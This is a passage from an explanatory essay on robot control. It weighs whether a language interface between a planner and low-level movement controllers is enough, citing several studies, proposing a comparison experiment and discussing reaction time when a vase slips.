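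Vectors can carry details that people rarely put into words, such as how grip and balance should change together. Engineers can also train two networks to exchange whatever vectors produce the best movements, whether or not a person can understand them. These advantages matter mostly in the lower layers, so a robot could keep talking to its owner in English while fewer and fewer of its internal messages were in any human language.

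### Is an interface enough?

On one view, a language interface is enough, as long as the lower layers have a command for every difference in movement that a request might call for and the planner knows when to use each one. If this is right, better planners and larger sets of commands should steadily close the gap, and a controller trained without language should work as well as one trained with it if both have the same commands.

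The opposing view is that language has to shape the system's concepts at every layer. "Careful" applies to an old vase, a cracked plate and a sleeping cat for different reasons, and each requires a different movement. A controller without a concept of fragility would need separate training for each case. If this view is right, robots will keep failing when asked to handle an object in a way that nobody labelled for that object, even if their planner is excellent.

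Galanti and colleagues' results support the first view for requests about what to do. Park and colleagues' results are mixed. More detailed labels made the robots more responsive, as the first view predicts. However, as the second view predicts, the improvement did not extend to unfamiliar instructions.

The second view also has to explain why controllers built from vision-language models were so bad at acting on good advice, even though their backbones were shaped by language. Jiang and colleagues found that, as in the RoboFollow tests, language in the backbone was not enough for instructions to govern a robot model's movements. Changing the instruction altered the movements the researchers could decode from the model's intermediate layers, but the instruction's tokens contributed only weakly to its final movements.

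An experiment could compare the two views by training two controllers on the same recordings and commands, one starting from a vision-language model and the other from a model trained only on video. Both would learn to move eggs gently and towels quickly, and then a planner would send each a command to move a vase gently. If the first controller did better on many such new combinations, language below the interface would be helping. If they did equally well, the interface would probably be enough.

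Engineers have a reason to send the controller some of a command's meaning in advance, because the planner may react too slowly. A vase that slips from table height hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A controller like Figure's can update about 80 times before then, but a planner may not have time to detect the slip and write a new command. To protect the vase, the controller would need a signal before the slip that the vase requires care, either a concept of fragility or a simple setting for grip and speed.
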